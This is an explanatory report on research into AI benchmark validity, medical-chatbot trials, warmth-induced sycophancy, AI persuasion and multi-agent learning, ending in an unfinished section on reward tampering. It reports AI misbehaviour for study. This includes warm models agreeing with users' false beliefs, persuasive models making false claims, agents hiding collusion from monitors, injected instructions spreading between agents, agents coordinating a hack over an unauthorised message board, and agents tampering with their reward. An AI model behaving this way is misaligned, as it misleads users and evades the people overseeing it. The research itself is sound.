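GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of school mathematics word problems. A question might be: "A baker makes 24 rolls, sells half of them in the morning and a third of the rest in the afternoon. How many are left?" A program marks the model right only if its final answer is exactly 8. GSM8K's creators described such problems as useful for testing informal reasoning. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is said to measure, so GSM8K has high construct validity if models that score well on it are good at reasoning.

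Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judge that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics. But a score can understate or overstate how well a model reasons. A model that reasons well may lose points by misreading a sentence or making an arithmetic mistake. A model can also gain points through contamination, which means that test questions, or very similar ones, were in its training data. For example, a model that has memorised a fifth of the questions and can solve 75% of the others will score 80%, although it can solve only 75% of new problems. Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination.

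A score of 80% is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can solve school problems. It is much weaker evidence that the model can reason in general, such as by finding a contradiction in a contract, because no question tests that.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks from psychology that compare scores across benchmarks. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). The scores should also be less closely related to scores for different abilities (discriminant validity). If GSM8K scores predicted trivia scores just as well as they predicted other mathematics scores, GSM8K might just be measuring how large a model is. In their work on safetywashing, Ren and colleagues argue that many safety benchmarks fail the second check, because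 their scores rise with general capability.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* is mainly a review of how researchers build benchmarks. The OII led the project, which involved 42 researchers from institutions including AISI. They selected the papers in three steps:

1. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for the word "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". This left 2,189.
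2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removed papers that were off the subject, which left 522.
3. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper, such as what the benchmark was meant to measure and where its questions came from. Of the papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 53% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

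These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer independently checked 46 of the papers, the agreement between the two reviewers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish themselves, and everything since 2024. But a few misjudged papers would not explain such a large shortage of statistics.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and apply them to GSM8K as an example.

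| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Clear, but it combines reading comprehension with logical reasoning |
| Measure nothing else | Arithmetic also affects scores, and the benchmark has no built-in calculator |
| Choose representative questions | Varied and checked by people, but without reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a problem, because the questions were new |
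| Prepare for contamination | No secret set of questions |
| Use statistics to compare models | Several runs, with a measure of how much the scores varied |
| Analyse the errors | Not done by its creators, although others did so later |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explains how it improves on earlier sets, but not how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

Some of the recommendations conflict. Keeping a set of questions secret protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking their quality. Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark than free-text answers but less like most real use. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to follow all eight recommendations, and ask researchers to explain why they skip any.

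### Is 84% better than 80%?

Suppose one model scores 80% on a benchmark of 100 questions and a rival scores 84%. If the questions are a random sample of all those the benchmark could have asked, the usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The first model's margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or about 8 points, so its true ability could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Luck affects both models' scores, so the margin for the difference between them is larger, at about 11 points, and a 4-point lead is well within it.

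A fairer comparison would use the fact that both models answered the same questions. At best, the rival got everything the first model got right, plus four more questions. If the models were equally good, each question on which they differ would be like a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. So even this result would be weak evidence that the rival is better. By the simpler method, the benchmark would need about 700 questions for a 4-point lead to exceed the margin.

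Ranking many models makes the problem worse. If 20 models all had a true ability of 80% and their luck was independent, the top score on 100 questions would typically be about 87%. A company could then announce that it had the leading model even though all 20 were equally good.

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the margin of error but doesn't correct a biased selection. Only 17% of the benchmarks in the review used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from an exam. Because the exam bans calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is little evidence of how a model handles large numbers.

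### When people ask for medical advice

Even a valid, precise benchmark tests the model alone. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, models such as GPT-4o get near-perfect results on tests of medical knowledge, and health authorities are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who need that knowledge can get it from the models.

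In a randomised trial, 1,298 people in the UK each received a scenario written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. They had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, according to Adlam's *LLM chatbots look smart in tests*). A control group used whatever they would normally rely on, such as online searches or their own judgement.

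Participants who used a language model made no better decisions than the control group, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The research group goes further in its summary, saying that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. Even the weaker finding shows that a high score on a medical examination doesn't establish that a chatbot helps patients.

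Communication broke down at three points:

- Participants often didn't know which facts the model needed.
- The models gave very different answers to slightly different versions of a question.
- Replies often mixed good advice with bad, and participants struggled to tell which was which.

A made-up example illustrates how much these failures can matter. Suppose a user mentions the decisive symptom 60% of the time, the model then gives the right advice 95% of the time, and the user picks that advice out of the reply 70% of the time. The user ends up with the right advice in about 40% of cases (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7). Increasing the model's 95% accuracy to 100% would raise this only to 42%, while having the model always ask about the decisive symptom would raise it to about 67%. A medical examination can't measure this difference, because its questions already include the relevant facts.

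Developers might hope to avoid expensive trials by having another language model play the patient. But simulated patients didn't predict how badly real people would do, according to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*

### Warmer models make more mistakes

A benchmark can also miss a problem because its questions don't reflect how people talk. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training chatbots to sound friendly, as many developers do, makes them less accurate. They suspected it might, because people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting others, and models learn from text that people wrote.

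They took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models on the result, from Llama with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version on four sets of questions. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. Warmth training raised the error rate by:

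- 8.6 percentage points on medical questions
- 8.4 points on common misconceptions
- 5.4 points on conspiracy theories
- 4.9 points on trivia

The average increase was 7.4 points. It grew to 11.9 points when the user also said she was sad, and to 11 points when she suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user says she is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

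A developer who relied on the usual checks would have missed most of this and could easily have concluded that the new personality was harmless. Warmth training hardly changed the models' scores on GSM8K or on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

To test whether warmth caused the extra mistakes, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on new conversations doesn't by itself explain the extra mistakes. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

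This is strong evidence that training for warmth can make a model less accurate, but not that it has to. A company's training would be more elaborate than a set of rewritten conversations, and it could reward warmth and accuracy together. The study also gives little reason to distrust benchmarks in general, since all four of its question sets came from popular ones. Comparing the two versions of each model on those questions revealed the problem, and adding a sentence about the user's feelings made it easier to see.

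### How persuasive are chatbots?

Some properties of a model can only be measured in experiments with people. Persuasiveness is one, because it depends on whether people change their minds. The largest persuasion experiments come from a team at Oxford and AISI that includes Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield, who have posts at both.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

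The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computation would add 1.6 points, and that giving it personal information about the user adds about 0.4. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy they tried, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

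They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Developers therefore don't need the resources of a leading AI company to build a highly persuasive model.

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making many claims, since telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

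### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, in points, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

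| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it didn't significantly improve their results. The AI's messages usually had 294 words and appeared almost at once. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, with about 50 words per message and a delay of about 90 seconds. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

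Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across the 13 groups and conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims correlated closely with the persuasive effect. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because the limits also changed the length and pace of the conversation. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims without becoming detectably more persuasive, although the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

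In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7p per person, and the AI by about 21p.

These results look like the opposite of those from the medical trial, where talking to a model gave people no advantage. One explanation is that a patient has to supply the right facts and recognise good advice, but someone can be persuaded without doing either. In the persuasion experiments, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. Participants in the medical trial had similar difficulty telling good advice from bad. Users' ratings of a chatbot are therefore a poor measure of its accuracy.

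The persuasion experiments also have a validity problem, because an opinion reported straight after a conversation may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. The lasting effect of one conversation is therefore small, though it could matter if people talk to persuasive models often.

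### Would newer models or real patients change the results?

The three models in the medical trial date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. They could prompt users for missing symptoms, or give one clear recommendation instead of a mixture. But better medical knowledge alone wouldn't solve the problem, since the older models already had plenty. The persuasion results suggest that longer, more detailed replies wouldn't help someone who can't tell which parts are true. The trial is now weak evidence of how current chatbots perform, but it is still a good reason to test them with people.

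Paid participants also differ from patients. Someone who reads about a headache can't say whether it is getting worse, and has less reason to keep asking questions than someone in pain. A real patient might therefore get more from a chatbot, but might also be too frightened or ill to describe the symptoms well. The control group read the same kind of scenarios, so the comparison between the groups is fair, but the result may not hold for people who are actually ill. Participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to take part and typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation, while many voters would ignore the message.

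Adam Mahdi, a senior author of both the benchmark review and the medical trial, wants AI systems to be tested rigorously with real users, as new medicines are. But a medicine stays the same after its trial, while companies replace their models every few months. When the medical trial was published in February 2026, the models it tested were about two years old.

Some of this delay comes from publishing rather than from working with people. The warmth study needed people only to check ratings, but *Nature* published it more than eight months after receiving it. The experiments on expert persuaders ended in May 2026, and the preprint followed in June. A team that keeps its scenarios, software and pool of participants ready could repeat a trial much faster for each new model. Trials would still be too expensive to run for every update, so it makes sense to use benchmarks for routine checks and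 save trials for uses where bad advice could seriously hurt someone.

### The call for better measurement

In *Flying blind into the AI age* (September 2026), Osborne and Barez wrote that better tools are urgently needed to measure the safety of advanced AI. This continues Osborne's argument that measurement is falling behind the technology.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is more sceptical of measurement as a basis for oversight. It argues that models have learned to "perform for the test" and that the measurements are not independent of the systems they are supposed to check. It proposes basing oversight on continuing learning and inquiry instead.

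This criticism is strongest against fixed public benchmarks such as GSM8K, which developers can train for, even unintentionally. It is weaker against a randomised trial in which a model succeeds only if people make better decisions. A model might still behave differently if it recognised the trial, but recognising it would be harder when the messages come from ordinary people who ask in their own ways.

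Trials can't replace benchmarks for the most dangerous abilities, however. It would be unethical, for example, to let people try to build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps them. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as biology questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and a high score on these may not mean that a model could help with a real weapon. A low score may also be inconclusive, because the test could have left out the kind of help an attacker needs most.

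## What can go wrong when AI agents interact?

AI agents that each work well alone can still get in each other's way, ruin something they share, or cooperate at other people's expense. Oxford researchers have studied these problems mostly in simple games. The games predict some of what language-model agents do but leave out many of the options those agents have.

### Why several learners are harder than one

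Reinforcement learning is easiest when the same action keeps having the same effect. When several agents learn at once, the effect of an action can change, because each agent is part of the others' environment and keeps changing as it learns. Suppose two warehouse robots often meet in a narrow aisle. Each reasonably concludes from past encounters that the other will usually give way. Both then stop giving way and collide, because those encounters no longer predict what the other will do.

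The problem is easier if the agents are a team with one shared reward. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018), from Shimon Whiteson's group at Oxford, presents a method for training such teams. The agents train together in a simulator, where a central network has information about the whole scene. After training, each agent acts only on what it can observe itself.

During training, each agent learns a value for each of its actions, and a mixing network combines these into a value for the team. The mixing network has no negative weights, so the team's value never falls when an agent's value rises. If each agent picks the action it values most, the combined choice also has the network's highest value for the team. With five agents and ten actions each, this means comparing 50 numbers instead of 100,000 combinations.

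An older method adds up the agents' individual values, which can be misleading. Suppose two robots earn 8 points if both lift a crate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The sums that best fit these scores value lifting together at 6.5, so the team would choose another job worth 7. The older method made this mistake in a test game. QMIX can represent the true values, and it also did better in simulated battles in the video game StarCraft II.

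QMIX can't fully represent tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment. The robots in the aisle face such a task, because moving left helps only if the other robot also moves to its own left.

### Cooperating out of self-interest

Many agents won't share a reward, because they will work for different people. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, the first number in each cell is agent 1's reward and the second is agent 2's:

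| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating always lowers an agent's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2. In a single game, each agent scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the −1 they each get if both cooperate to the −2 they each get if both defect.

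Cooperation can earn more than defection if the game repeats. An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. An opponent that always defects against it earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, while one that always cooperates earns −1 every round. But independent learners rarely discover this. At the start of training, neither agent responds much to the other, so defecting earns an extra point per round and both learn to defect.

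Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method called LOLA, in which an agent allows for how the other will learn. Let a and b be the numbers that determine the two agents' behaviour, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner changes a to increase V₁(a, b), as if b were fixed. A LOLA agent changes a to increase:

V₁(a, b + h∇_bV₂(a, b))

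Here ∇_bV₂ is the direction in which changing b raises agent 2's reward fastest, and h is the size of agent 2's next learning step. Since that step depends on a, agent 1 can choose its behaviour partly to influence what agent 2 learns.

For example, suppose agent 1 copies the other's last move with probability a and otherwise defects, while agent 2 cooperates with probability b. Their average rewards per round in the long run are:

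V₁ = −2 + 2b − ab, and V₂ = −2 − b + 2ab

The slope of V₂ as b rises is 2a − 1, so agent 2 learns to cooperate more only if agent 1 copies it more than half the time. If a and b both start at 0.5 and h is 0.5, raising a to 0.6 has these effects:

| | a | b | Agent 1's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| After it, if agent 2 doesn't learn | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.30 |
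| After it, if agent 2 takes one learning step | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.16 |

An ordinary learner considers only the second row and copies less. A LOLA agent considers the third and copies more.

### How often did cooperation emerge?

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times on the repeated game. Each agent had five adjustable probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table shows how often the agents' behaviour matched tit-for-tat, and their average reward per round.

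| | Tit-for-tat, ordinary learners | Tit-for-tat, LOLA | Reward, ordinary learners | Reward, LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation of each learning step | 20.8% | 81.0% | −1.98 | −1.06 |
| Learning steps estimated from play | 20.0% | 66.4% | −1.98 | −1.17 |

The figure of about 20% for ordinary learners overstates how cooperative they were. If a fifth of those pairs had cooperated, their average reward would have been about −1.8. An agent that always defects also answers defection with defection, so it probably counts as matching tit-for-tat some of the time.

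LOLA also worked with neural networks, in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins. An agent gets a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. The share fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's settings from behaviour, as real agents usually would.

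A LOLA agent also gains when its opponent doesn't use LOLA. Against an ordinary learner, it averaged −1.28 and the learner averaged −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, which averaged −1.99 each.

### What later methods changed

LOLA agents plan only one learning step ahead, which is sometimes not far enough. If h is 0.1 in the worked example, agent 2's next step raises b only to 0.52. Agent 1 then gets −1.27, worse than before, so it has no reason to copy more. Five such steps would have raised b to 0.6 and made the change worthwhile.

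Another weakness is that LOLA treats its opponent as an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA agents interact, each models the other incorrectly. *COLA* (2022) tries to remove this inconsistency. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), each agent acts on the expectation that the other will adjust, and both can end up worse off. That paper combines LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

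*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduces M-FOS, an agent that treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a longer game. In each turn of that game, M-FOS chooses how to behave for a while, and the opponent then learns from the result. M-FOS doesn't need access to the opponent's learning rule, and it can accept a loss now for a gain many steps later.

An agent that can teach others to cooperate can also teach them to accept exploitation. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that M-FOS agents commonly exploit ordinary learners, while two M-FOS agents trained together learn to reciprocate. A developer who trains an M-FOS agent only against ordinary learners may therefore unintentionally produce an exploitative agent.

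### Checking every equilibrium

LOLA's results depend on how the agents learn. In his work on rational verification, Michael Wooldridge instead studies which outcomes are possible if every agent pursues its own goal sensibly. This work relies on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, define rational verification as checking whether a property holds when the agents' strategies form an equilibrium. The engineer specifies what each agent wants, and the system's behaviour follows from that, whereas in ordinary verification she specifies the behaviour herself. EVE, a program described in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), can check whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium or in all of them.

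In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that play tit-for-tat are in equilibrium and always cooperate. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by cooperating alone. The property "both agents cooperate" therefore holds in some equilibria but not in all. That may be enough for a designer who can recommend a strategy to everyone, but a regulator who can't control the agents would want a property that holds in every equilibrium.

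Rational verification takes a lot of computation, which Gutierrez and Wooldridge call a key barrier to its wider use. EVE also needs each agent's goal as a logical formula, such as "the car eventually crosses the junction". Nobody can write down a language-model agent's goals that precisely, and the agent may not pursue them rationally. The method is better suited to small systems whose rules and goals engineers control, such as an automated auction.

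### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. Lewis Hammond's co-authors include Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt.

| Failure | The agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two cars block an ambulance because they follow different rules |
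| Conflict | Different but partly compatible | Yes | Several agents overfish a lake |
| Collusion | Often competing | No | Pricing programs keep petrol expensive |

To show miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Two agents can therefore each follow their training correctly and still fail together, though the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers built in the disagreement.

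Conflict can arise even if every agent is aligned with its own user. An assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone had such an assistant, nobody could get a table. In a test called GovSim, 15 language models managed shared resources such as fish and pasture. Even the most advanced kept the resource from running out only 54% of the time.

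Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations provide indirect evidence of collusion. Stations began to adopt them widely in 2017, and adoption raised profit margins by 9% at stations with competitors and by 28% where there were only two stations. Nobody observed an agreement between the algorithms, but collusion is easiest between two sellers, which fits the larger increase there. The algorithms could have learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Agents could also hide their collusion from the people who monitor them.

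Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent can pursue a selfish goal more effectively. So even if every model is capable and aligned with its user, somebody still has to change the agents' incentives or monitor the group to solve these problems.

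### Safe agents, unsafe systems

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research programme for securing systems of interacting agents. It argues that security in these systems is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. For example, one office agent might be allowed to read private files but not to contact anyone outside the company, while another can send emails but not open the files. If the first can pass text to the second, together they can leak a private file, which neither could do alone.

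An attack can also spread from agent to agent. In the public competition described earlier, about one in thirty attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeded. Suppose each hijacked agent passes its instructions to ten others with the same success rate. Three hijacked agents will then hijack only one more on average, and the attack will die out. If each contacts sixty others instead, it will hijack two on average, and the attack can keep growing. Testing one agent wouldn't reveal this difference, because each agent is equally vulnerable in both cases.

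The programme also covers people who work with the agents, since an attacker might deceive an employee who approves an agent's work. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want researchers to develop safer ways for agents to communicate, and ways to contain attacks and trace who caused them. These measures have drawbacks. Stopping the two office agents from exchanging text would prevent the leak, but they could no longer work together on a report.

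Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deliberately include threats that are possible but not yet widely observed. This is sensible while companies are still designing their systems, because security is harder to add later. It also means readers can't tell from the paper which threats are most likely, so a company with a limited budget would need other evidence to decide where to start.

### Do simple games predict what language models do?

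Recent language models behave much as game theory predicts for selfish players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma above with 3 points added to every reward. In one-off games, all six always defected.

Earlier models were more cooperative. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated at least as much as a typical person. A repeated game gives more reason to cooperate, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason contributed less to a shared pot than other models did. One explanation is that newer models are closer to the rational players that game theory assumes.

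Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways, each of which makes cooperation possible for selfish players in theory:

- The same players meet repeatedly.
- Players meet new partners but can check their past behaviour.
- Players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance.
- Players can sign contracts to pay each other depending on what they do.

Contracts and mediators worked best. Suppose two agents in the original game agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 0 − 2 = −2, while cooperating earns −1. Against a defector, cooperating earns −3 + 2 = −1, while defecting still earns −2 because the payments cancel out. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. But someone has to enforce the contract, which may be difficult when the agents belong to strangers.

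Repetition worked much less well when partners varied. All four changes could help, as the theory predicted, but it didn't predict how much each would help. Other experiments have found influences that don't appear in a table of rewards. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that a longer memory makes language-model agents less inclined to cooperate, although tit-for-tat needs some memory to work in repeated games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models made different choices when given information about how similar their partners were.

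LOLA's central idea has also carried over to language models in a limited form. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that nobody had really applied opponent shaping to them. That October, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) did so with a model of about 2 billion weights. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, as Foerster's had. An agent trained to influence its opponent's learning could exploit that opponent in competitive games and improve the result for both in cooperative ones. But the setup was still close to the original toy problem, with single-letter answers and games of 20 rounds.

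A more important difference is that many language models in use don't change their weights after each conversation, though they can adapt within one. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained models of this general kind against varied partners, and the models learned to adapt during play. This made them open to extortion, but when both sides could put pressure on each other, they learned to cooperate. Opponent shaping, the idea behind LOLA, could therefore matter even for agents whose weights are fixed.

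The games are least informative about actions their designers didn't include. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days. An agent that can only cooperate or defect can't set up a message board, so researchers also need tests in which agents have real tools and can find new ways to communicate.

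## When does an AI agent have a reason to tamper with its reward?

An agent has a reason to tamper with its reward when its actions can change the process that produces the reward, and changing it would raise the agent's score. Researchers can often identify this from a simple diagram of the agent's situation. Predicting whether a trained system would act on that reason is harder, because training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce a system that seeks reward. But training can reinforce cheating whether or not the system seeks reward. In a 2026 experiment led from Oxford, cheating appeared within five training steps.

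### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node represents the agent's choice, a utility node represents what the agent maximises, and chance nodes represent everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent has that information when it chooses. Any other arrow means that one thing affects another.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to match each user's interests without manipulating their opinions to make their clicks more predictable.

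| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Original opinions → model of opinions | The model reflects what the user thinks |
| Model of opinions → posts | The system has this model when it chooses posts |
| Original opinions → later opinions | Her views partly persist |
| Posts → later opinions | The posts influence her |
| Posts → clicks | Some posts attract more clicks |
| Later opinions → clicks | Her views affect what she clicks on |

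An agent has a control incentive on something, X, if influencing X is a way to change its own utility. With a single decision, this is possible only if the diagram contains a path of this form:

decision → … → X → … → utility

The system can't alter the user's original opinions, so it has no control incentive on them. But a path runs from posts through later opinions to clicks. Suppose a moderate user clicks on 40% of mixed posts and 30% of angry ones. Repeatedly showing her angry posts would polarise her, and she would then click on 50% of them, so angry posts get more clicks than mixed ones only because they change her opinions.

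Everitt and colleagues prove that no test using the diagram alone can do better, because every such path creates a control incentive for some choice of numbers. But the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is. If the polarised user clicked on only 35% of angry posts, the arrows would be the same, but mixed posts would earn more. The test also assumes that the agent chooses optimally and that the arrows are correct.

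The same test applies to tampering. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on how tidy a room looks on camera, the robot might hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens. A path then runs from the robot's decision through the blocked camera to its reward.

Of the five authors, only Ryan Carey was at Oxford. The others were at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and one was also at the University of Toronto. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), also from DeepMind, presented an earlier version of the method.

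### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The recommender then gets no extra reward for changing her opinions, but it still gets more reward for choosing posts she likes. The prediction must not include the effects of earlier posts, or the recommender will again have an incentive to change her opinions.

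Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this into a general method. Sebastian Farquhar, who also worked on semantic entropy, was at both Oxford and DeepMind. Carey was at Oxford and Tom Everitt at DeepMind. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that reach the reward by permitted paths:

ordinary objective = clicks(posts, opinions after those posts)

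path-specific objective = clicks(posts, opinions after default posts)

If mixed posts are the default, the path-specific objective scores posts as if the user stays moderate. Angry posts therefore score 30% instead of 50%. The system chooses mixed posts, which score 40%, and the company loses 10 clicks for every 100 posts.

The loss of reward can be much larger. In a small simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push her into a river. An ordinary agent pushes her and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to push her, so it takes the long route and earns 1. If she falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short route and has no reason to pull her out.

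In this example, designers could just subtract points for pushing people. The method is for things that designers can't easily score and that an agent could easily harm by trying to influence them, such as a person's political beliefs. It can also protect the reward process itself. The agent judges future outcomes by its current scoring rule, so it gains nothing by changing the rule.

Removing an agent's incentive to cause side effects doesn't eliminate them. Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

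Engineers also have to estimate what would have happened under the default. Experiments generally can't reveal this over more than one step, because nobody can observe how a user responds to angry posts while her opinions develop as if she had seen mixed ones. Engineers can calculate it in a simulator, but they need further assumptions for real users.

### The message and what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent that has to learn its goal from its observations would probably find a reason to tamper with its reward. Michael Cohen and Maike Osborne were at Oxford.

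Suppose a person sends the cleaning robot a reward of 1 whenever the house is clean. At least two hypotheses fit everything the robot has observed:

- The reward tracks the world, so the goal is a clean house.
- The reward tracks the signal, so the goal is to receive a 1, however it arrives.

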